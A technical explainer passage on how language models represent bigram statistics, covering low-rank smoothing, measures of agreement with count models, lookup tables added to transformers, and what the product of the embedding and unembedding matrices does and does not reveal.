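Parikh and colleagues combine a low-rank table with the original counts. For bigrams, their model first uses the discounted counts, as in Kneser–Ney smoothing. The probability freed by the discount goes to the low-rank table, and a second discount passes part of that on to the Kneser–Ney distribution over next words. They build the table from the square roots of the counts, which reduces the influence of very frequent pairs. Raising the counts to the power zero instead would turn every observed pair into a 1, and the rank-one approximation would then be the Kneser–Ney distribution.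 Because the original counts preserve the detail, the table can have a rank of only around 100 for a vocabulary of a million words. The counts play a similar role to the sparse matrix that holds the exceptions in Hutchinson and colleagues' model.

The full models used two or three preceding words, and Parikh and colleagues compared them with the strongest form of Kneser–Ney they had:

| Training text | Kneser–Ney perplexity | With low-rank tables |
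| --- | --- | --- |
| English, 14 million words | 100.1 | 95.2 |
| Russian, 3.5 million words | 260.2 | 239.0 |
| English, 837 million words | 77.9 | 75.7 |
| Russian, 521 million words | 289.6 | 264.6 |

Perplexity fell by 3 to 5% in English and by 8 to 9% in Russian. The Russian text has a vocabulary of 1.3 million words, so many possible word pairs are missing from the counts even though the text is 521 million words long.

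### Measuring agreement with the counts

How closely a trained model matches a bigram count model depends on the measure. The most direct measure is the loss gap, which is the trained model's loss minus the count model's loss on the same text. On the training text, the gap is the trained model's average excess loss per token, so bad predictions for rare tokens barely affect it. On new text, the gap doesn't measure distance from the counts, because two models can have the same loss while making different mistakes.

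We can also calculate the KL divergence for each row and weight all rows equally. This exposes errors on rare tokens, but also the noise in their counts. If a token with 100 equally likely successors occurs only once in the text, even a model with the correct probabilities has a divergence of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats from the counted row. In the reverse direction, from the model to unsmoothed counts, the divergence is infinite whenever a row has an empty cell, because softmax gives that cell some probability.

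A third approach compares surprisals. The surprisal of a token is −ln q, the loss that a model has when that token comes next. We can run both models over the same text and compute the correlation between their two lists of surprisals. Correlation ignores any constant offset or change of scale, so it can be nearly perfect for a model whose probabilities are clearly wrong. In the four-token language, compare the width-1 model with an overconfident one that squares every true probability and rescales each row to sum to 1:

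| Model | Excess loss (nats) | Correlation of surprisals with the true table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Width 1 | 0.013 | 0.96 |
| Overconfident | 0.131 | above 0.999 |

The overconfident model has the higher correlation, although its excess loss is ten times as high. The width-1 model has a correlation of 0.96 even though it gives "the" and "a" identical rows. In real text, rare next tokens have high surprisals in almost any reasonable model, so two models can correlate strongly without agreeing about which tokens go together. Correlating PMI values instead would remove the shared effect of token frequency.

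Larger models may match bigram counts only early in training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides the training of a two-layer attention-only transformer with about three million parameters into stages. The model learned bigram statistics in the first stage and common longer sequences in the second. Anyone comparing a larger model with the counts therefore needs to report how far training had progressed.

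### Lookup tables in large language models

Several groups have recently added large lookup tables to full transformers, so that the layers don't have to reconstruct common short sequences. Many of these tables store learned vectors instead of counts. They usually have fewer rows than there are possible sequences, so a hash function assigns each sequence to a row, and some sequences share a row by accident.

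In *MoME*, Li, Sigal and Liao (2026) tested a table keyed by the previous and current tokens together, which can hold information about which token follows a given pair. Adding this table, with 151 million parameters, to a transformer with 135 million lowered the validation loss from 0.8785 to 0.8636 bits per byte of text, or by 1.7%. However, a table of the same size keyed by the current token alone reached 0.8633, and the difference between the two results is smaller than the variation between training runs. The gain may therefore have come mostly from the extra parameters rather than the pairs. The tables have different shapes, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the key.

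*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian et al., 2026) tested hashed tables at a larger scale, in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their sub-networks for each token. The researchers moved about a fifth of the inactive parameters from the sub-networks to the tables, keeping the total number of parameters and the computation per token fixed. This lowered the validation loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109 in models with about 10 billion parameters. A version with 27 billion parameters also gained 3.4 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 5.0 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. Moving too many parameters made the models worse. To save rows, the researchers first merged tokens that differ only in details such as capitalization, which cut a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%. Merging is a cruder form of the sharing between tokens that a low-rank table learns.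 *NGM* (2026) lists several other models with learned tables, including Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which also uses hashing.

In *The COUNT*, Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026) count sequences of up to six tokens in a large training corpus, and for each history of one to six tokens they store the most frequent next tokens. During training, their model looks up the histories that match the current text, takes eight likely successors for each, and averages their unembeddings, weighted by scores based on the counts. It adds the result to the current token's embedding before the first layer. For a history of one token, this average is close to the weighted average of successors' unembeddings towards which gradient descent pushes e_i in a zero-layer transformer, but the counts supply it without any training.

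In models with 60 million to one billion parameters, the tables lowered the loss as much as 46 to 89% more computation would have. The largest table takes up 797 gigabytes, but a computer can store it in ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than graphics processor memory. Interpolating the counted probabilities with the model's output helped less than adding them at the input. These gains don't measure the value of pair counts alone, because Magnusson and colleagues always included longer histories. In a model with 190 million parameters, histories of up to six tokens worked better than those of up to three.

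Counts are also easy to replace. Magnusson and colleagues counted sequences in mathematical, biomedical and legal texts and, after training, mixed the resulting tables into the general one with a weight of one quarter. This lowered the loss on tasks in all three fields without changing the model's parameters.

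## Can the table be read from the embedding matrices of a full transformer?

Every transformer has an embedding and an unembedding matrix, so we can multiply the two to get a V by V table of logits from a model of any depth. The table's contents depend on how much of the bigram statistics the layers supply.

### The direct path

A transformer keeps a running vector for each position in the text. The vector starts as the embedding e_i of the current token, and each layer reads it and adds its own output to it. After the last layer the vector is e_i + r, where r is the sum of everything the layers have added. Leaving out layer normalization for the moment, the logits are

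W_U (e_i + r) = W_U e_i + W_U r

The term W_U e_i, the direct path, is column i of W_U W_E, which is what a zero-layer transformer with the same two matrices would output. The term W_U r contains everything the layers compute, whether from earlier tokens or from the current token alone.

Elhage and colleagues point out that the direct path can affect only the bigram statistics, since it receives only the current token. But training fits the sum of the direct path and the layers' contribution, not W_U W_E alone. Where the layers already supply part of a bigram log-probability, the direct path only has to supply the rest. Elhage and colleagues therefore expect W_U W_E to hold a kind of "residual", largely exceptions such as "Barack Obama".

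A remainder of this kind can look very unlike the table it belongs to. In the language of "the", "a", "cat" and "dog", suppose that a layer adds (0.677, 0) to the vector after an article and (−0.693, 0) after a noun. The embeddings then need only their second coordinate, which records the noun that an article favours. The whole model still makes perfect predictions, but the direct path alone doesn't:

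| Predictions after "the" | the | a | cat | dog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Direct path alone | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

After a noun, the direct path gives all four tokens the same probability. Its excess loss is 0.188 nats, hardly better than the 0.205 nats of a uniform guess, and its surprisals have a correlation of only 0.35 with the true ones. So W_U W_E can contain some of the bigram statistics and still approximate them poorly when used as the whole table.

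### Removing the layers

Chang and Bergen tested the stronger claim that W_U W_E is the bigram table. In three trained models, they set every parameter to zero except the embeddings, the unembeddings and the layer normalization parameters, so that the layers added nothing and r disappeared. They then correlated the surprisals of the reduced models with those of a bigram model. In a second version, they inserted a learned d by d matrix L between the two matrices, so that the table became W_U L W_E.

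| Model | Width | Full model | Embeddings only | With linear map L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 0.690 | 0.305 | 0.615 |
| Pythia 1B | 2,048 | 0.632 | 0.628 | 0.936 |
| GPT-2 small (replication) | 768 | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.921 |

Chang and Bergen conclude that the embeddings of these models don't reproduce the bigram structure of a zero-layer transformer. The low correlations in the fourth column support this, since a good bigram table would have a correlation close to 1. The weaker claim about a remainder also predicts low correlations, so they aren't evidence against it.

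For two of the three models, the embeddings alone match the bigram surprisals about as well as the full model does. The full model departs from the bigram table because it uses earlier tokens to make better predictions, whereas the embeddings do so because they lack part of the table. Even a correlation of 0.68 may be due in large part to token frequency.

Full models resemble bigram models more closely early in training. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2021) found that the predictions of four language models first approached the unigram distribution, then the bigram distribution, and then moved away from both. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) found the same progression, followed by a phase for longer sequences, in more than 1,400 checkpoints of transformers and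 other networks. Both findings concern the output of whole models, so they don't show that the bigram statistics are in W_U W_E.

### Is the linear map too strong a test?

Chang and Bergen cut a smaller network out of each model and trained it to imitate bigram predictions. They then fit L by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalizes large coefficients, so that L e_i came close to that network's final vector.

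The result is good news for low-rank bigram tables in general. W_U L W_E still has rank at most d, and it is the table of a zero-layer transformer whose embeddings are L e_i. At width 768, such a table reached a correlation of 0.921 with real bigram surprisals. (Correlation can hide overconfidence, so its loss may still be well above the conditional entropy.)

The result's implications for the original embeddings are much less clear, because a high correlation could come partly from the fitting. Even if the embeddings were random, L could give the d most common tokens exactly the right vectors, since a d by d matrix can send any d linearly independent vectors to any d targets. If token frequencies follow Zipf's law, those tokens make up about 60% of a text at width 768 and about 70% at width 2,048.

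*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* measures how well a linear map aligns the embedding and unembedding matrices. In a version of OLMo-1B with separate matrices, the average cosine similarity between a token's embedding and its own unembedding is 0.012. Fitting a linear map from one matrix to the other raises it to 0.574.

Chang and Bergen raise this problem themselves, because the tuned lens, a popular interpretability method, also fits linear maps. It estimates what a model would predict at an intermediate layer by mapping that layer's vectors to the output. If such a map can extract bigram predictions from the input embeddings, before any layer has run, finding a prediction this way doesn't show that the model had already made it. Applying the unembedding without a map can instead miss information that is present in a different basis.

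The embeddings do matter. Pythia 160M reached 0.615 and the GPT-2 replication reached 0.921, although the two models have the same width and their maps therefore have the same number of coefficients. GPT-2 shares one matrix between input and output and Pythia doesn't, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Pythia 1B also keeps its matrices separate and reached 0.936.

In a further experiment, Chang and Bergen kept the trained embeddings and unembeddings, filled the layers with random numbers, and searched for a subset of them that would reproduce bigram predictions. The correlations with those predictions were between 0.965 and 0.986. With random embeddings as well, the same search reached between 0.76 and 0.90. Trained embeddings evidently contain useful bigram information, but a flexible enough search gets a fairly high correlation without them. The equivalent control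 for the linear map L would be to fit it to random embeddings.

### What smaller models show

In small models, some of the table can be read without any map. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) trained one-layer transformers on TinyStories, with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and no biases or normalization. In a model of width 512, the largest entries of the direct path included "each" followed by "other", "thank" followed by "you", and completions of split words, such as "exper" followed by "ience". They report that the embeddings generally learn the clearest bigrams, while the MLP helps more with tokens such as "pre", whose continuation depends on the context. Their list contains only the 20 largest entries, so it doesn't show how accurate the rest of the table is.

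The largest entry in a row can also be meaningless. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) examines another one-layer transformer with a 4,096-token vocabulary, which has width 256 and was trained on English text and code. Its largest direct-path logit after the token "IN" belongs to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. When this entry affects the model's predictions, it makes them slightly worse.

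Such an entry can survive because the model can't set its entries one by one. The two matrices contain about 2.1 million numbers, and the table has 16.8 million entries. Training also has little reason to correct an error that the rest of the model outvotes. To measure this, Turner and colleagues estimate how much the predictions would change if they removed an entry of size w in the row for i and the column for j:

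½ w² × (average of p_j (1 − p_j) at the positions where i occurs) × π_i

Here p_j is the full model's probability for token j. This is the quadratic approximation to the KL divergence, applied to a single logit. When the other paths keep p_j near zero, even a large w has little effect. By this measure, "utions" has about a thousandth of the effect of the most important entries after "IN". The top two are "T" and "E", and "E" is the correct continuation in "ACETYLCHOLINE", the example that led to this row.

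Sorting the entries of W_U W_E by size is therefore an unreliable way to find which bigrams a model has learned. Turner and colleagues' measure works better, but it requires running the full model on a large amount of text, so it relies on more than the embedding matrices.

Separate embeddings in larger models may also retain a lot of noise from their random initialization. After 20,000 training steps, OLMo's input embeddings still had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with their starting values, compared with 0.56 for the unembeddings. At a cosine of 0.87, about three quarters of a vector's squared length still lies along its starting direction. The dot products of that part with the unembeddings add noise to every row of W_U W_E, and the layers can learn to compensate for it.

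### Shared embeddings

Tying the two matrices, so that u_j = e_j, saves the largest share of parameters in small models. In Pythia, which keeps them separate, the two matrices hold 73% of the parameters in the 70-million-parameter model but about 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Qwen3 models with up to four billion parameters share one matrix, and those with eight billion or more use two. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 share one matrix, while DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 don't.

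With a shared matrix, the direct path is symmetric, so "cat" after "the" has the same logit as "the" after "cat". The probabilities can differ, because softmax divides each row by its own total Z_i, but the symmetry remains in the pair frequencies. For any two tokens,

Z_i q(j|i) = exp(e_j·e_i) = Z_j q(i|j)

If we generated a long text from this table, each token would occur in proportion to its Z_i, and "the cat" would be as common as "cat the". This symmetry remains if we add an output bias b_i for each token i, but the token frequencies become proportional to Z_i exp(b_i), where Z_i now includes the biases.

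A shared matrix also favours repetition. If i is the token with the longest vector, then for every token j,

e_j·e_i ≤ |e_j| |e_i| ≤ |e_i|² = e_i·e_i

so without a bias, no token has a higher logit after i than i itself. In practice the effect can extend to nearly the whole vocabulary. In a discussion on the Alignment Forum, Aryaman Arora reported that multiplying GPT-2's shared matrix by itself almost always puts the input token first. In GPT-Neo, an open replication of GPT-3, the token with the longest vector comes first whatever the input is. GPT-Neo's embeddings all contain the same large constant vector, so the angles between them are small and the lengths decide the ranking.

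The four-token language shows how badly these restrictions can fit a bigram table. Articles should have similar rows because nouns follow both of them. But giving "the" and "a" similar vectors raises the logit of "a" after "the", which should be low. The best zero-layer transformer with a shared matrix does not separate articles from nouns, however wide it is. It uses 0.317 as the vector for "the" and "cat" and −0.317 for "a" and "dog", which captures a little of the tendency for "the" to be followed by "cat" more often than "dog". Its excess loss is 0.200 nats, compared with 0.205 for a uniform guess and zero for a width-2 model with separate matrices.

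In a deep model with a shared matrix, then, the layers have to supply most of the grammar, and W_U W_E mainly shows which tokens have similar vectors. The GPT-2 replication still has the highest embeddings-only correlation in Chang and Bergen's test. A table that wrongly ranks repetition first can score fairly well on this test because surprisals depend on the tokens that actually came next, which are seldom repeats of the current one.

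### Normalization

Most transformers normalize the final vector before the unembedding. The simplest version divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which gives every vector a length of √d, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Standard layer normalization also subtracts the average coordinate before dividing, and adds a fixed learned vector at the end. We should merge the gains and the subtraction into W_U before reading the table, but we can't merge the division, because the divisor depends on the vector.

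In a zero-layer transformer, the division in the normalization step multiplies every logit in row i by √d/|e_i|. Applying it to the hand-picked width-2 model, with all gains equal to 1, would nearly double the logits after "the" and change the probabilities from 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3 to about 0.03, 0.03, 0.69 and 0.25. Halving the unembeddings would almost restore the original probabilities, but the embeddings of "the" and "cat" have slightly different lengths. Restoring them exactly requires a third coordinate that makes all the embeddings equally long and is zero in every unembedding. In general, normalization prevents a model from using an embedding's length to control how concentrated the probabilities in its row are.

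It also limits the logits. With gains of 1, the logit of j can't exceed √d |u_j|, which is about 27.7 for an unembedding of length 1 at width 768. A model can no longer make its predictions more extreme by lengthening the embeddings, only by using longer unembeddings or larger gains.

In a full transformer, the divisor depends on e_i + r and so changes with the context. The more the layers add, the smaller the logits of the direct path become. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that merging normalization into the neighbouring matrices works only up to this variable scale. The same scaling affects Chang and Bergen's experiment. If an embedding normally accounts for a tenth of the final vector's length, then once the layers are removed, normalization scales it to full length and its contribution to the logits becomes ten times as large. The ranking within a row of W_U W_E stays the same, but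 the surprisals change, and so can their correlation with the bigram model's.

### Biases and token frequency

If a model has an output bias b_j = ln p(j) for each token j, the bias supplies the whole unigram term, and the matrices only need to satisfy

u_j·e_i = PMI(i, j) + c_i

*Emergence of the transformer architecture as the score of entropic laws* (2026) derives the same kind of bias in a mathematical model of transformers, where the logits include the logarithm of a base distribution over tokens. A separate output bias uses none of the width, so all d coordinates are available for associations between tokens. In a model with this bias, we should compare W_U W_E with the PMI table instead of the table of log-probabilities.

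A transformer without an output bias can produce the same effect if its layers always add some fixed vector v, which contributes u_j·v to the logit of j in every context. Elhage and colleagues note that the biases inside attention-only transformers mostly amount to biases on the logits. The fixed vector added at the end of layer normalization works the same way. It uses up one direction of the unembeddings, but the token frequencies it supplies don't appear in W_U W_E. Chang and Bergen kept the layer normalization parameters when they removed the layers, so some of the agreement they measured may come from this fixed vector and not from W_U W_E.
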